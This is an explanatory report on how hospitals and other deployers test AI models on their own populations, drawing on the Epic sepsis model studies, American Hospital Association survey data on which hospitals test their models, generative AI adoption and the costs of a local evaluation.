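# Who can afford to evaluate AI locally, and what can be done for deployers that cannot

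## What is local evaluation of an AI system, and why is the developer's own test not enough?

Local evaluation means testing an AI system on the population, task and working routine of the organisation that will use it. The developer builds the system and usually sells or licenses it, and the deployer uses it on its own patients, pupils, residents or customers. Deployers include a hospital that buys software to predict which patients will develop sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection), a council that buys a program to sort housing applications, and a bank that buys one to score loans. Most of the published evidence comes from health care, where researchers can compare a system's predictions with hospital records of what happened to each patient.

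Developers test their products before they sell them, usually by scoring the model on data they held back when building it. Researchers call this internal validation. External validation uses data from another place or period. Local evaluation tests the model at the site that will use it, which neither of these does. An external validation in Boston measures how the model performed there, not how it would perform at a clinic in rural Montana. The clinic can run its own test before the system goes live, afterwards, or both.

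### What a test measures

Any such test needs labels, the correct answers used to score the system's output. For a sepsis model, the label records whether the patient had sepsis, and someone has to determine that from charts, laboratory results or bills. The table uses invented counts for a hospital that ran a sepsis model on 1,000 admissions and set it to flag those above a chosen score, called the threshold.

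| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 790 | 800 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of true cases that the system flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. The positive predictive value is the share of flags that are right, here 40 of 200, or 20%. A lower threshold would catch some of the ten missed patients but also cause more false alarms.

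Discrimination is the ability of the scores to separate patients who have the condition from those who do not. It is usually measured by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC). Pairing each of the 50 patients with sepsis with each of the 950 without gives 47,500 pairs, and the AUC is the share of those pairs in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random scoring has an AUC of 0.5. The AUC cannot be calculated from the table, which contains the flags but not the scores behind them. Because the AUC does not depend on the threshold, it is useful for comparing studies but tells a ward little about how many alarms to expect.

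Calibration is how closely predicted risks match the rates at which events happen. If the model gave the 200 flagged patients an average risk of 30%, it predicted 60 cases, but only 40 occurred. A model can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated, which matters when staff read the score as a probability.

The same model might be used at a hospital where only 20 in 1,000 admissions involve sepsis. If it still catches 80% of those cases and raises false alarms at the same rate among everyone else, it will flag 16 patients correctly and about 165 wrongly. Its positive predictive value will drop from 20% to about 9%, even though the model hasn't changed.

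### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known case of a disappointing local result is Epic Systems' sepsis model. Epic, whose electronic record software has about 41% of the US inpatient market, released the model in 2018 to score patients for sepsis risk, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Epic's documentation gave an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, from three sites. In 2021 a University of Michigan team led by Andrew Wong published a test on the university hospital's own patients. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports that the test covered 38,455 hospitalisations, 6.6% of them with sepsis, and found an AUC of 0.63. At the threshold the team examined, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (its positive predictive value), so staff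 would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

Part of the gap came from how sepsis was labelled, rather than from differences in Michigan's patients. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained in University of Michigan IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had counted cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and had dated the onset to when a clinician acted. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of the federal health agencies and discarded alerts that came after treatment had begun. Singh added that Epic's analysis was not wrong, since the two sides had defined onset differently. The figure of 0.63 therefore measures performance on a harder task, which is closer to what ward staff want to know, namely whether the software warns them before they have noticed the sepsis themselves.

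The model performed little better at other hospitals. Patel and colleagues pooled three studies covering 11 sites and found an AUC of 0.65. In one of those studies, the AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals. The same review found that Epic's deterioration index, which predicts intensive-care transfer or death, performed about as well as Epic reported, with a pooled AUC of 0.79 against the company's 0.80. But individual results for the index ranged from 0.63, in a small group of Covid patients, to 0.85, so a developer's figure can be right on average and still be wrong for a particular buyer.

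Epic has since replaced the sepsis model with version 2, released in 2022, which each customer can retrain on local records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92. Version 1, which ran silently at the same sites, reached 0.65 to 0.84. Version 2 is a real improvement, and its results agree with Epic's own estimate of 0.83 to 0.86.

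It did not remove the need for a local test. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, one site had to set its threshold at 14 out of 100 and another at 37. A hospital that copied its neighbour's setting could miss many more cases than it expected, or overwhelm its nurses with alarms. At those thresholds, between 13% and 26% of flags were correct. All four health systems had retrained the model first, so their results don't show how it performs at a hospital that uses it as delivered. Epic advises customers to retrain on at least 35,000 encounters, which could take a very small hospital years to accumulate. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still running version 1.

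### Why results change from site to site

An AI model's performance can vary between hospitals partly because their patients differ. Wong and colleagues found the model weakest at the two university hospitals that take the most complicated cases, and strongest at the two systems that include community or safety-net hospitals. Their explanation is that sepsis that starts outside hospital and appears in the emergency department is easier to predict than sepsis that develops during a long stay. The model may therefore work better at a smaller hospital than at the famous one where the developer tested it. Even nearby hospitals can differ. *Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* compared four hospitals in the same area and the same health system. A longer stay was associated with a higher risk of readmission at two of them and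 a lower risk at a third.

Hospitals also differ in what their staff record, and a model can use only what is recorded. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) uses the term "clinical presence shift" for a change in when staff record information and which information they record. If doctors at the first hospital order a certain blood test only when they are worried, the model can learn to treat the existence of a result as a danger sign, but that pattern does not hold at a hospital that orders the test for everyone. Across the five intensive-care databases used in *Cross-Silo Federated Learning for Predicting Successful Mechanical Ventilation Weaning*, the share of missing values for albumin, a blood protein, ranged from 42% to 99%. Epic's second sepsis model is also affected, because it gives no reliable score in the first hour unless a blood count is available,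 and hospitals differ in how fast they produce one. The four-site study had to leave out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases for this reason, so its AUCs do not cover them.

Changing the definition of the outcome can change a result even when the patients and the software stay the same. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) ran version 2 of the sepsis model silently on 198,494 encounters in the Mass General Brigham hospitals in Massachusetts and scored it against three standard definitions of sepsis (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*).

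- The definition common in research (Sepsis-3) yielded 5,832 cases and an AUC of 0.89.
- One based on the federal measure for hospital quality reporting (SEP-1) yielded 2,366 cases and an AUC of 0.94.
- The public-health surveillance definition (Adult Sepsis Event) yielded 3,881 cases and an AUC of 0.85.

The AUC also depends on whether it is calculated per hospital stay or per score. In the four-site study, it ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 when the researchers judged each hospital stay as a whole, but from 0.75 to 0.86 when they judged every score by whether sepsis followed within four hours. A buyer who compares two vendors' AUCs without asking about either choice may be comparing measures of different things.

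Staff responses to alerts can also distort a model's measured accuracy. If a nurse acts on a correct warning and the patient never deteriorates, the record shows a false alarm. A model therefore looks less accurate the more deterioration it helps prevent. Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated this effect in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When alerts raised the probability of treatment by 16 percentage points, the observed sensitivity was off by about 40% of its true value and the positive predictive value by about 65%, though the model's real accuracy had not changed. With sepsis, alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. An alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics, and because those orders are part of the usual definition of sepsis, the alert helps produce the label that confirms it. Wong and colleagues raise this as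 a possible bias in their own results, though sepsis rates at their sites did not rise after the new model went live. A hospital avoids both problems if it runs the software with the scores hidden from staff.

Finally, drift is a change in performance over time at a single deployer. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) examines a score that the US Veterans Health Administration computes for more than five million patients to predict who will die or enter hospital within 90 days. Among the 10% of veterans with the highest scores, the prediction came true for 18.3% in 2016 and 14.3% in 2020, an increase of about 18,288 false positives. The researchers found no significant drift between 2016 and 2018; the decline came around the start of the Covid pandemic.

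Most of that decline occurred because the score flags the top tenth of veterans every year, while the share of all veterans who died or entered hospital fell from 3.8% to 3.0% over the same years. Sensitivity hardly changed. But a manager who used the flags to plan care still ended up with more flagged veterans who neither died nor entered hospital, and could have learned this only by checking the score again.

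### Mortality models in ten intensive-care units

The Epic studies test one commercial product, and their methods differ. Singh, Mhasawade and Chunara (2022) made a more controlled comparison in *Generalizability challenges of mortality risk prediction models*. They used records of 70,126 intensive-care stays at 179 US hospitals in 2014 and 2015. For the tests between hospitals, they kept the ten with the most stays and drew 1,631 stays from each, so that sample size could not explain the differences. At each hospital they trained a simple statistical model to predict death in hospital from age, 12 physiological measurements and whether the stay was for planned surgery. They then tested each model at the other hospitals and repeated the process on 100 random subsamples.

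The median AUC after a move was 0.801, and the middle half of results lay between 0.778 and 0.832. The typical loss from the home hospital's score was only 0.018, and at least a quarter of the moves improved the score. But some transfers went badly, and models from the hospital with the most stays lost a median of 0.087.

Calibration declined more. The researchers measured it by the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted risks are spread correctly and below 1 when they are too extreme, meaning too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. The median slope was 0.853, and the middle half ran from 0.725 to 0.983. The researchers also compared the share of deaths that the models missed in two broad racial groups. The median difference was about 9 percentage points, with the larger share missed sometimes in the minority group and sometimes in the majority. Neither the AUC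 nor the slope indicated this difference.

When Singh and colleagues pooled hospitals into four regions, the losses in AUC and calibration nearly vanished. This supports training on many hospitals, though the regional models also had about three times as much data to learn from. The racial differences shrank but did not disappear. All ten hospitals were among the larger contributors to the database, so the study has no direct measurements for very small hospitals.

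### One external validation or recurring local ones?

*All models are local* (Youssef, Pencina and colleagues, 2023) concludes from evidence of this sort that medicine should stop treating external validation as the decisive test. (The paper cites the intensive-care study as a test on 179 facilities, but only ten took part in the transfers between hospitals.) It argues that researchers choose external datasets because they are available, and that these datasets seldom resemble the places where the product will be used. A pass at one hospital supports a claim about that hospital in that period, but vendors sell the same model across countries. An AUC also does not show whether decisions improve, because that depends on how each site acts on the score.

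Their strongest point concerns operational inputs, their term for data that reflect how a hospital delivers care as well as the patient's biology. In Stanford HAI's *Healthcare Algorithms Don't Always Need to Be Generalizable* (2022), Nigam Shah, a co-author and chief data scientist at Stanford Health Care, says that a model that predicts heart disease from physiology ought to work everywhere, but one that predicts readmission depends on discharge planning and local habits. He would be suspicious of a readmission model that worked equally well in Palo Alto and Mumbai.

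One proposal is to replace the single external test with recurring local validation, a practice borrowed from the software industry. Each site first tests the model on its own past records, then runs it in silent mode and compares the model's output with what happened to the patients. If necessary, the site retunes the model on data from the silent phase. After launch, the site repeats the check periodically for as long as the model is in use.

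Few researchers object to local tests, but they disagree about whether external validation is still necessary. *From bedside to bench* holds that it is essential for any tool meant to be used outside the place where it was developed, while granting that no tool is ever fully validated and that validation must be repeated as care changes. *Bridging the Artificial Intelligence Translation Gap in Perioperative Pulmonary and Respiratory Complications* takes a middle position, recommending local and silent testing for a model that one institution will use and external validation for a model that will be used elsewhere. This position seems more sensible for software buyers, because if a model has already failed at five hospitals, they learn for free that it is hardly worth testing at a sixth. Some models do work at other sites. *Hyper-inflammation and immunosuppression* cites Sepsis Watch, a sepsis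 model that held up across different health systems, though the paper describes such results as uncommon.

A harder problem is that the proposal assumes the deployer can carry it out. Youssef and colleagues expect access to historical data to become normal in health care, and they recommend the silent phase for sites that lack such data. They reject relying on a validation at a similar hospital, because nobody has a validated measure of similarity and two hospitals with the same patients may work quite differently.

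*Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) is an early attempt at such a measure. It uses a generative model to score how closely each patient at an outside hospital resembles those at the development hospitals. Prediction errors were larger for less similar patients, and some apparent failures were due more to unfamiliar patients than to a model unfit for the patients it was meant for. The score helps with the first of the two objections, but it doesn't account for laboratory routines or staffing, so a hospital with no test of its own would still have to guess at their effects.

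### Language-model products

Software that drafts discharge letters or asks patients about their symptoms produces free text, which usually has no single correct answer to use as a label, so testing it locally takes more human work. The tester collects cases from the deployer's own files and words the prompts as local staff and patients would, with their abbreviations and names for drugs. If a clinic's patients write in Somali or Tagalog, the test has to include those languages. People who know the work, such as the clinic's own doctors, use written criteria to grade the answers for errors, omissions and advice that does not fit the services available nearby. It helps to have two of them grade the same answers separately, because experts disagree and the deployer needs to know by how much.

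Local differences in how clinical notes are written can affect how well software processes them, just as local recording habits can affect a sepsis model. *Clinical Context Variables Collectively Rival Model Choice in Embedding-Based Retrieval* reports an earlier comparison of two Mayo Clinic sites, which found that the structure and wording of notes differed considerably between their record systems. These differences affected how well language-processing software carried over from one to the other, even though both sites belonged to the same organisation.

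*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (2026) gives a recent example of what has to be set locally. It concerns AI agents that run on a hospital's own computers and conduct consultations over several turns. A further step scores whether the agent has gathered enough evidence, and the system uses that score to accept the result or pass the case to a clinician. According to the study, each hospital must use a sample of its own cases to calibrate the score thresholds, the wording of the assessment prompt and the setting that controls randomness in the output, rather than simply copy them from another hospital. Even with the randomness set to zero, a consultation that takes a different course can end in a different score. Testing on past cases before launch also does not replace monitoring errors afterwards. The study's cost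 accounting leaves out the time clinicians spend on review, which may be the scarcest resource the test requires of a small clinic.

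## Which organisations test AI on their own population, and which do not?

Most of the figures on who tests AI locally come from hospitals in the United States. The American Hospital Association surveys them on information technology each year, and recent surveys ask whether they have tested their AI models on their own data. In January 2025, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and four colleagues published one of the first national analyses of the answers in *Health Affairs*, covering 2,425 acute-care hospitals that responded in 2023. *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools for accuracy* (McDill, 2025) reports that about 65% of hospitals used predictive models, such as software that scores a patient's risk of sepsis or readmission. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested their models for accuracy and 44% for bias, meaning whether a model makes more mistakes for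 some groups of patients than for others.

Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals were more likely to test if they built models of their own, had higher operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. Nong's team thought in-house developers tested more because building a model and testing one take similar skills. But nearly four in five hospitals using predictive models had models from their electronic records supplier, and 24% had no others. Hospitals were also more likely to test if they used models to predict risks for inpatients than if they used them for outpatient follow-up or billing. The researchers suspected that staff wrongly regard administrative software as low-risk.

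Some of the 39% of hospitals outside Nong's 61% may still have tested some of their models, because the survey let hospitals answer that they had tested all, most, some, few or none. *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024* (Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues, 2025), published in September 2025 by the federal office that funds the survey, found that 80% of users in 2023 had tested at least a few models for accuracy and 63% had tested all or most. Nong's 61% is so close to 63% that it almost certainly refers to all or most models.

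In 2024, 82% of hospitals using AI had tested at least a few of their models for accuracy, and 71% had tested all or most. For bias, the shares were 74% and 57%. The share doing any testing had hardly changed since 2023, but the hospitals that tested were covering more of their models. The 2024 survey also covered checks after launch, which the 2023 survey had not. It found that 79% of hospitals using AI had checked at least a few models after launch, and 58% had checked all or most.

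### Testing by type of hospital

Individual groups of hospitals differ widely from the averages. The table gives the share of hospitals with predictive AI that reported each kind of test. Chang and colleagues do not state whether this breakdown counts hospitals that tested any of their models or only those that tested all or most, but its figures average out at the lower rates, which are those for all or most models. Critical access hospitals are a federal category of very small, mostly remote hospitals.

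| Type of hospital | Accuracy, 2023 | Accuracy, 2024 | Bias, 2024 | Checks after launch, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 44% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 66% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 59% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Not critical access | 63% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Rural | 57% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 65% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
| Under 100 beds | 61% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
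| 100 to 399 beds | 64% | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 65% | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Government-owned | 55% | 53% | 43% | 48% |
| Non-profit | 60% | 72% | 55% | 56% |
| For-profit | 85% | 83% | 83% | 81% |

Independence from a hospital system matters more than size or remoteness. In 2024, independent hospitals trailed system members by 35 percentage points on accuracy testing. Critical access hospitals trailed the rest by 15 points, and hospitals with under 100 beds trailed the largest by 9. A small hospital that belongs to a system can use the system's analysts, which probably explains why critical access hospitals did better than independent ones.

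The gaps also widened between 2023 and 2024. Accuracy testing rose by 10 percentage points among hospitals in a system and fell by 3 among independent hospitals. The rate stayed at 59% among critical access hospitals and rose by 11 points among the others. Nearly all of the national improvement therefore happened at hospitals that were already ahead. These changes should be read with caution because a somewhat different set of hospitals answered each year, and the federal analysis does not include a test of whether the changes within each group could be due to chance.

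The gap between record systems was of similar size. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 80% of customers of Epic, the market leader, tested all or most models for accuracy, compared with 52% of customers of all other suppliers. These comparisons do not adjust for one another, and Epic's customers may be larger and richer, which could explain the gap. The high rates at for-profit hospitals are harder to interpret because only 222 of them took part, and if many belong to the same few chains, the rates may reflect only those chains' policies.

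### Not using AI and using it untested

The table covers only hospitals that have predictive AI, and many do not. In 2024, 86% of hospitals in health systems used it within their electronic records, compared with 37% of independent hospitals. The share was 50% for critical access hospitals and 80% for other hospitals. Hospitals without AI and hospitals with untested AI are both disadvantaged by what researchers call the digital divide, but they have different problems.

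Multiplying the adoption rates by the accuracy-testing rates divides all hospitals, roughly, into three groups.

| Type of hospital | No predictive AI | Uses it and tests all or most models | Uses it without reporting such tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 63% | 15% | 22% |
| System member | 14% | 65% | 21% |
| Critical access | 50% | 30% | 21% |
| Not critical access | 20% | 59% | 21% |
| Rural | 44% | 34% | 22% |
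| Urban | 19% | 61% | 20% |

About a fifth of hospitals of every type use predictive AI without reporting that they have tested most of it for accuracy. This group includes hospitals that tested only some of their models and hospitals that did not know how many they had tested. Independent hospitals are no more likely than system members to be in this group, but only because so few of them use predictive AI. If they adopted it at the same rate as system members and kept testing at their present rate, about half of all independent hospitals would be using predictive AI without reporting that they had tested most of it.

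How much a hospital loses by not using a model depends on whether the model works. A hospital that never installed Epic's disappointing first sepsis model may not have lost much. Nong's team found that critical access hospitals, other rural hospitals and hospitals in deprived areas were less likely to use models, and warned that in the long run the benefits of AI could go mainly to patients who are already well served.

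Many of these places will soon receive money to adopt AI. Zionts and Tahir (2026), in *Patients Wary of Governments, Companies Pushing AI as a Rural Healthcare Solution*, report that the $50 billion federal Rural Health Transformation Program is set to bring many AI tools to rural areas, although there is little evidence on whether such tools improve health or access to care there. If the programme pays for software but not for testing, the gap in testing will widen even as the gap in use narrows.

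Rural hospitals have little published research to rely on. In *Gaps in artificial intelligence research for rural health in the United States*, Brown and Davis (2025) screened about 2,600 papers published since 2010 and found only 26 on developing, using or testing AI in rural American care. Twelve of these dealt with data and research infrastructure, and 14 with predictive models. Four of the 14 tested a model on data from another period or place, but only one, a 2012 study of blood transfusion for trauma patients, used data from another place. None of the 26 dealt with generative AI, and half named a shortage of data or analytic resources as a limitation. The review may miss some testing because hospitals seldom publish their checks of purchased software, but rural hospitals cannot learn from other hospitals' unpublished checks.

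### How far to trust the survey answers

All the hospital figures are self-reported. The survey goes to the chief executive, with a request that the person who knows most about the hospital's information technology, usually the chief information officer, fill it in. Chang and colleagues found that at 55% of hospitals with predictive AI, a senior technology executive was among those accountable for evaluating it. Many respondents were therefore reporting on work they were responsible for.

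Only 51% of hospitals responded in 2024, down from 58% the year before. The analysts gave extra weight to answers from the kinds of hospital that responded less often, based on size, ownership, region and similar traits. This can correct for a shortage of small hospitals in the sample, but the results would still be skewed if the small hospitals with something to report about AI were more willing to respond than other small hospitals.

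Many respondents did not know whether their hospital had tested its models. In 2024, 15% answered "don't know" on accuracy testing, 21% on bias and 18% on checks after launch. Only about 3% said they had done no accuracy testing, since 82% reported at least some and the "don't know" answers appear to be part of the total. If the respondents who gave a definite answer were right, the share of hospitals that had tested at least a few models for accuracy is between 82% and 97%. But when the person best informed about a hospital's technology does not know whether anyone has tested its models, clinicians are probably not acting on the results.

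The biggest problem is the wording of the survey question. The American Hospital Association's *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), like earlier editions, asks hospitals what share of their models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system". It gives sensitivity and specificity (the share of people without the condition whom the model correctly leaves unflagged) as examples of accuracy, but does not define an adequate test. A hospital could truthfully answer "all models" after running them silently for a year, after reading through 50 charts, or after receiving a report that the vendor prepared from the hospital's records. The hospital does not have to give the number of cases, the date of the test or what it did about a bad result.

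The words "or health system" also let a small hospital count a test that its parent organisation ran on patients elsewhere. Results can differ even within one system, so such a test may not hold for a rural branch. Some respondents do seem to have answered for the whole system. Of the critical access hospitals with predictive AI, 44% reported using self-developed models, which a hospital with about 25 beds is unlikely to have built itself. The figures for system members may therefore overstate how often models are tested on a particular hospital's own patients. Independent hospitals had no parent's tests to count, so part of the 35-point gap could come from the wording of the question rather than from a difference in testing.

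A hospital can have a committee for evaluating AI without having much of a process. Chang and colleagues found that 66% of hospitals with predictive AI had a committee or task force accountable for evaluating it. *AI adoption is outpacing health system governance* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2025) describes a 2025 survey of 233 health systems by a financial managers' association and a research firm. In that survey, 88% used AI internally, but only 17% had both a mature governance structure and a fully formed AI strategy. The two surveys sampled different organisations, and governance is broader than testing.

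Robert Califf went much further when he was commissioner of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices in the United States. According to Scientific American's *Health Care AI Requires a Lot of Expensive Humans to Run*, he told an agency panel that he had "looked far and wide" and did not believe that a single US health system could validate an AI algorithm used in clinical care. Taken literally, his remark is hard to reconcile with 82% of hospitals reporting tests, or with the sepsis studies from Michigan and Mass General Brigham. The same article has other counterexamples. The University of Pennsylvania's health system found that a model that predicts death in cancer patients had become 7 percentage points worse during the Covid pandemic. Researchers at Yale compared six systems that warn of deteriorating patients and found huge differences between them, though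 processing the data took a supercomputer several days.

Califf offered no study to support the remark, but the evidence does support a narrower version of it. The counterexamples all come from large academic centres, and most of them measured how well a model predicted rather than whether it improved care. Ravi Parikh, who led the Pennsylvania study, said that many institutions do not routinely monitor their products. Jesse Ehrenfeld, a former president of the American Medical Association, said there was no standard he could point to for evaluating or monitoring a model in use. Without a standard, a hospital executive and an FDA commissioner can look at the same sensitivity figures and disagree about whether anyone has validated the model.

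The surveys are therefore better evidence of how hospitals differ than of how much testing they do overall. Independent hospitals have no obvious reason to describe their testing more modestly than system members do, and the gap between the two groups is probably too large to be explained entirely by the wording of the question. But the 82% figure is best read as the share of hospitals that have done something they regard as a test.

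### Generative AI

These results concern predictive models, and hospitals have since moved quickly into generative AI, which drafts notes, letters and messages. Everson, Nong and Richwine (2025), in *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, used the 2024 survey to ask whether the hospitals that tested their predictive models most thoroughly were also the first to adopt it. They counted three practices: testing for accuracy, testing for bias and checking after launch. A practice counted only if the hospital applied it to most or all of its predictive models. Of the hospitals with predictive models, 47% followed all three practices and 33% followed none. (The 33% had not necessarily tested nothing, since a hospital that tested a few of its models would fall into this group.)

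Among hospitals that tested AI, those that tested more thoroughly were less likely to be using generative AI already. It was running in the electronic records of 61% of hospitals that followed one practice, 55% of those that followed two and 40% of those that followed all three, compared with 28% of those that followed none. Among hospitals that already used generative AI or planned to within a year, those that followed all three practices were 12.1 percentage points less likely to be using it already than those that followed one, after adjusting for hospital characteristics (margin of error from 4.5 to 19.6 points).

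The researchers favour the explanation that careful hospitals wait for better evidence, and they suggest that the hospitals planning to adopt within a year were a mixture of cautious and inexperienced organisations. But the survey covers a single point in time, so it cannot show that testing slowed adoption. A hospital's choice of products and supplier seems to have mattered at least as much. Hospitals with predictive models from their record supplier were 22.4 percentage points more likely to be using generative AI already than hospitals whose models all came from other sources. Nearly half of Epic's customers had generative AI, compared with 16% of Oracle's and 3% of those of CPSI, a smaller supplier. Hospitals can switch on a new function that comes with their record system even if they have no capacity to test it. Going by the published percentages, about 23% of the early adopters that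 had predictive models followed none of the three practices.

By 2025, generative AI had overtaken predictive AI. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports that 77% of hospitals used generative AI and 69% used predictive AI, based on answers from 2,203 hospitals to the 2025 survey, which had a response rate of 55%. The paper compares the 77% with 32% in 2024, but the earlier figure counted only software built into the electronic record. Counted the same way, the 2025 figure is 61%, still almost double. The most common use, at 73% of hospitals, was software that listens to a consultation and writes the clinical note.

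Small remote hospitals took part in this expansion. After adjustment for other characteristics, critical access hospitals were 8.2 percentage points less likely than other hospitals to use predictive AI and 3.1 points less likely to use generative AI, though the second difference could easily be due to chance. Independent hospitals remained about 16 points behind hospitals that belong to a system in using generative AI and 24 points behind in using predictive AI. Richwine and colleagues think generative tools spread more widely because hospitals see them as lower-risk and because they depend less on well-organised data.

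For many small hospitals, then, the problem is shifting from not having AI to using it untested. Free text is also harder for them to test than risk scores, and it is unclear how many of them test it. In 2025, hospitals reported whether they had tested their generative tools on local data for accuracy, bias and performance after launch, but Richwine and colleagues do not give the answers.

The answers to the 2026 questions will show more about which AI tools hospitals use than about which ones they have tested. The American Hospital Association (2026) now asks whether hospitals use agentic AI, meaning software that carries out tasks on its own, such as scheduling appointments. It also asks about particular tools in routine use, including sepsis alerts and software that flags bleeding on head scans. But its questions on testing still group all predictive models together and all generative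 tools together, and none is specific to agentic AI. A hospital that has tested its appointment software but not its sepsis alert can answer "some models", and the results will not show which one it left out.

### Schools, local governments and small lenders

None of these surveys covers schools, local governments, community banks or credit unions, and the results should not be extended to them, because checking a model's output can be harder there than in a hospital. A hospital usually finds out within days or weeks whether a patient had sepsis. A credit union that buys a loan-scoring model may wait years to see which borrowers default, and it never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. A council that uses software to rank housing applications may have no agreed correct ranking to compare it with. A school can check an essay-marking program only if teachers mark the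 same essays. A finding that most hospitals test their models would therefore not show that most councils could, even with as much money.

Finance has the strongest tradition of checking models. Chang and colleagues describe its best practice as three lines of defence: the staff who use a model, a separate risk-management team and the internal auditors. They see a parallel in hospitals, 74% of which named more than one body as accountable for evaluating predictive AI. This arrangement requires an organisation large enough for separate risk and audit departments. In a credit union with a dozen employees, one person may do all three jobs, so the checks would not be independent.

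Recent research could help lenders decide what to test. In *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations*, Choong, Greene and colleagues (2026) asked specialists in US financial services how their organisations use AI. The answers included drafting credit memos, preparing reports of suspicious activity and supporting call-centre staff. The researchers, from the federal standards agency NIST and Carnegie Mellon University, then used a language model to expand these uses into 107 detailed test scenarios, with people reviewing the results at each stage. A small bank could take a scenario from such a collection instead of writing its own, but it would still need local cases and someone to judge the output.

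Choong and colleagues also suggest why it is hard to find out who tests in a field like this. Organisations may not want to reveal their internal processes or sensitive data, and practitioners often describe the most informative failures at workshops and panels rather than in publications. An organisation that has published no results may therefore still have tested, and a community bank cannot easily find out whether a product has already failed at a similar bank.

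## What does a local evaluation cost, and is cost the real obstacle?

Independent hospitals and hospitals with thin operating margins are less likely than others to test their AI models, which suggests they cannot afford to. Published costs for testing range from about three weeks of one person's time to more than $200,000, mainly because the figures cover different parts of the work.

### The steps and what drives their cost

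To start a local evaluation, someone has to decide which patients the test should cover, extract their records and the model's scores, and link the two. Writing the query for this takes about as long for 500 patients as for 50,000, so the cost is mostly fixed for each model. The cost falls if the deployer already keeps its records in a research database, because the next test can reuse much of the work.

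The next expense is labeling, which can cost more with every case. If the outcome is death in hospital, one query can label thousands of patients, but if a doctor has to spend ten minutes reading each chart, 300 labels take 50 hours. Running the model is another expense. For a risk score, the main expense is connecting the software to local records, and the computing costs almost nothing. A language model costs money for every case it processes.

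Analysts then compare the results by age, sex, ethnicity and similar traits. They can reuse their code from one model to the next, but they may need extra labelled cases to assess a small group. Studying the workflow takes interviews and observation on each ward to find out who will act on an alert and whether they have the time. A committee has to read the results and decide whether to launch the model, change its threshold or reject it. The cost of these last two steps depends little on the number of patients. Monitoring adds a cost every year.

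The cost of labelling depends less on the size of the hospital than it might seem. The number of labels a test needs depends mainly on how common the outcome is and how precise the result has to be. A hospital with 1,000 admissions a year would therefore have to label about as many cases as one with 40,000, though the smaller hospital may not have that many.

### The Stanford audit

*Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) gives a detailed account of the hours a local evaluation took at Stanford Health Care, the university's hospital system. The team audited two models that predict whether a patient will die within about a year. Clinicians wanted the predictions to help them choose which patients to ask about the care they would want near the end of life. The models were Epic's End-of-Life Index, which uses 46 inputs,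 and a Stanford model, which uses 13,189. The team tested both models on the cancer wards and in general hospital medicine, and also tested Epic's in primary care.

Waiting to see which patients died would have added a year or two to the audit, so the team asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a given patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care. An answer of "no" counted as a positive label. These labels were quick to collect but a doubtful substitute for actual deaths. Lu and colleagues cite a review of 16 studies that found the question's sensitivity for deaths ranged from 12% to 93%.

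The table shows the estimated person-hours.

| Task | Primary care | Cancer wards | Hospital medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating the sample size | 25 | 10 | 10 |
| Extracting Epic's predictions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Ethics-board approval to link doctors with patients | 9 | – | – |
| Asking doctors for labels | 25 | – | 22 |
| Arranging chocolates as a thank-you | 26 | – | 22 |
| Answering and recording the answers | 9 | 10 | 10 |
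| Processing and analysis | 41 | 58 | 44 |
| Presenting the results | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Surveying the decision-makers | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Total as reported | 145 | 88 | 111 |

The paper's headline figure of 115 person-hours is the average for one setting, and the three settings together took 344. At an assumed $100 an hour, that is an average of $11,500 per setting and $34,400 for all three. (The entries for hospital medicine add up to 118 hours, not 111.)

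The doctors' time was a small part of this. They supplied 982 labels in about 21 hours, at one or two minutes each. But in primary care and hospital medicine, where the team had to recruit colleagues, it spent 95 hours making requests and giving out chocolates to get about 13 hours of labelling. This effort produced response rates of 89% and 76%. The cancer wards needed no recruiting because two doctors on the research team labelled their own patients. A small hospital with one willing doctor could save time in the same way, though its labels would depend on that doctor's judgement.

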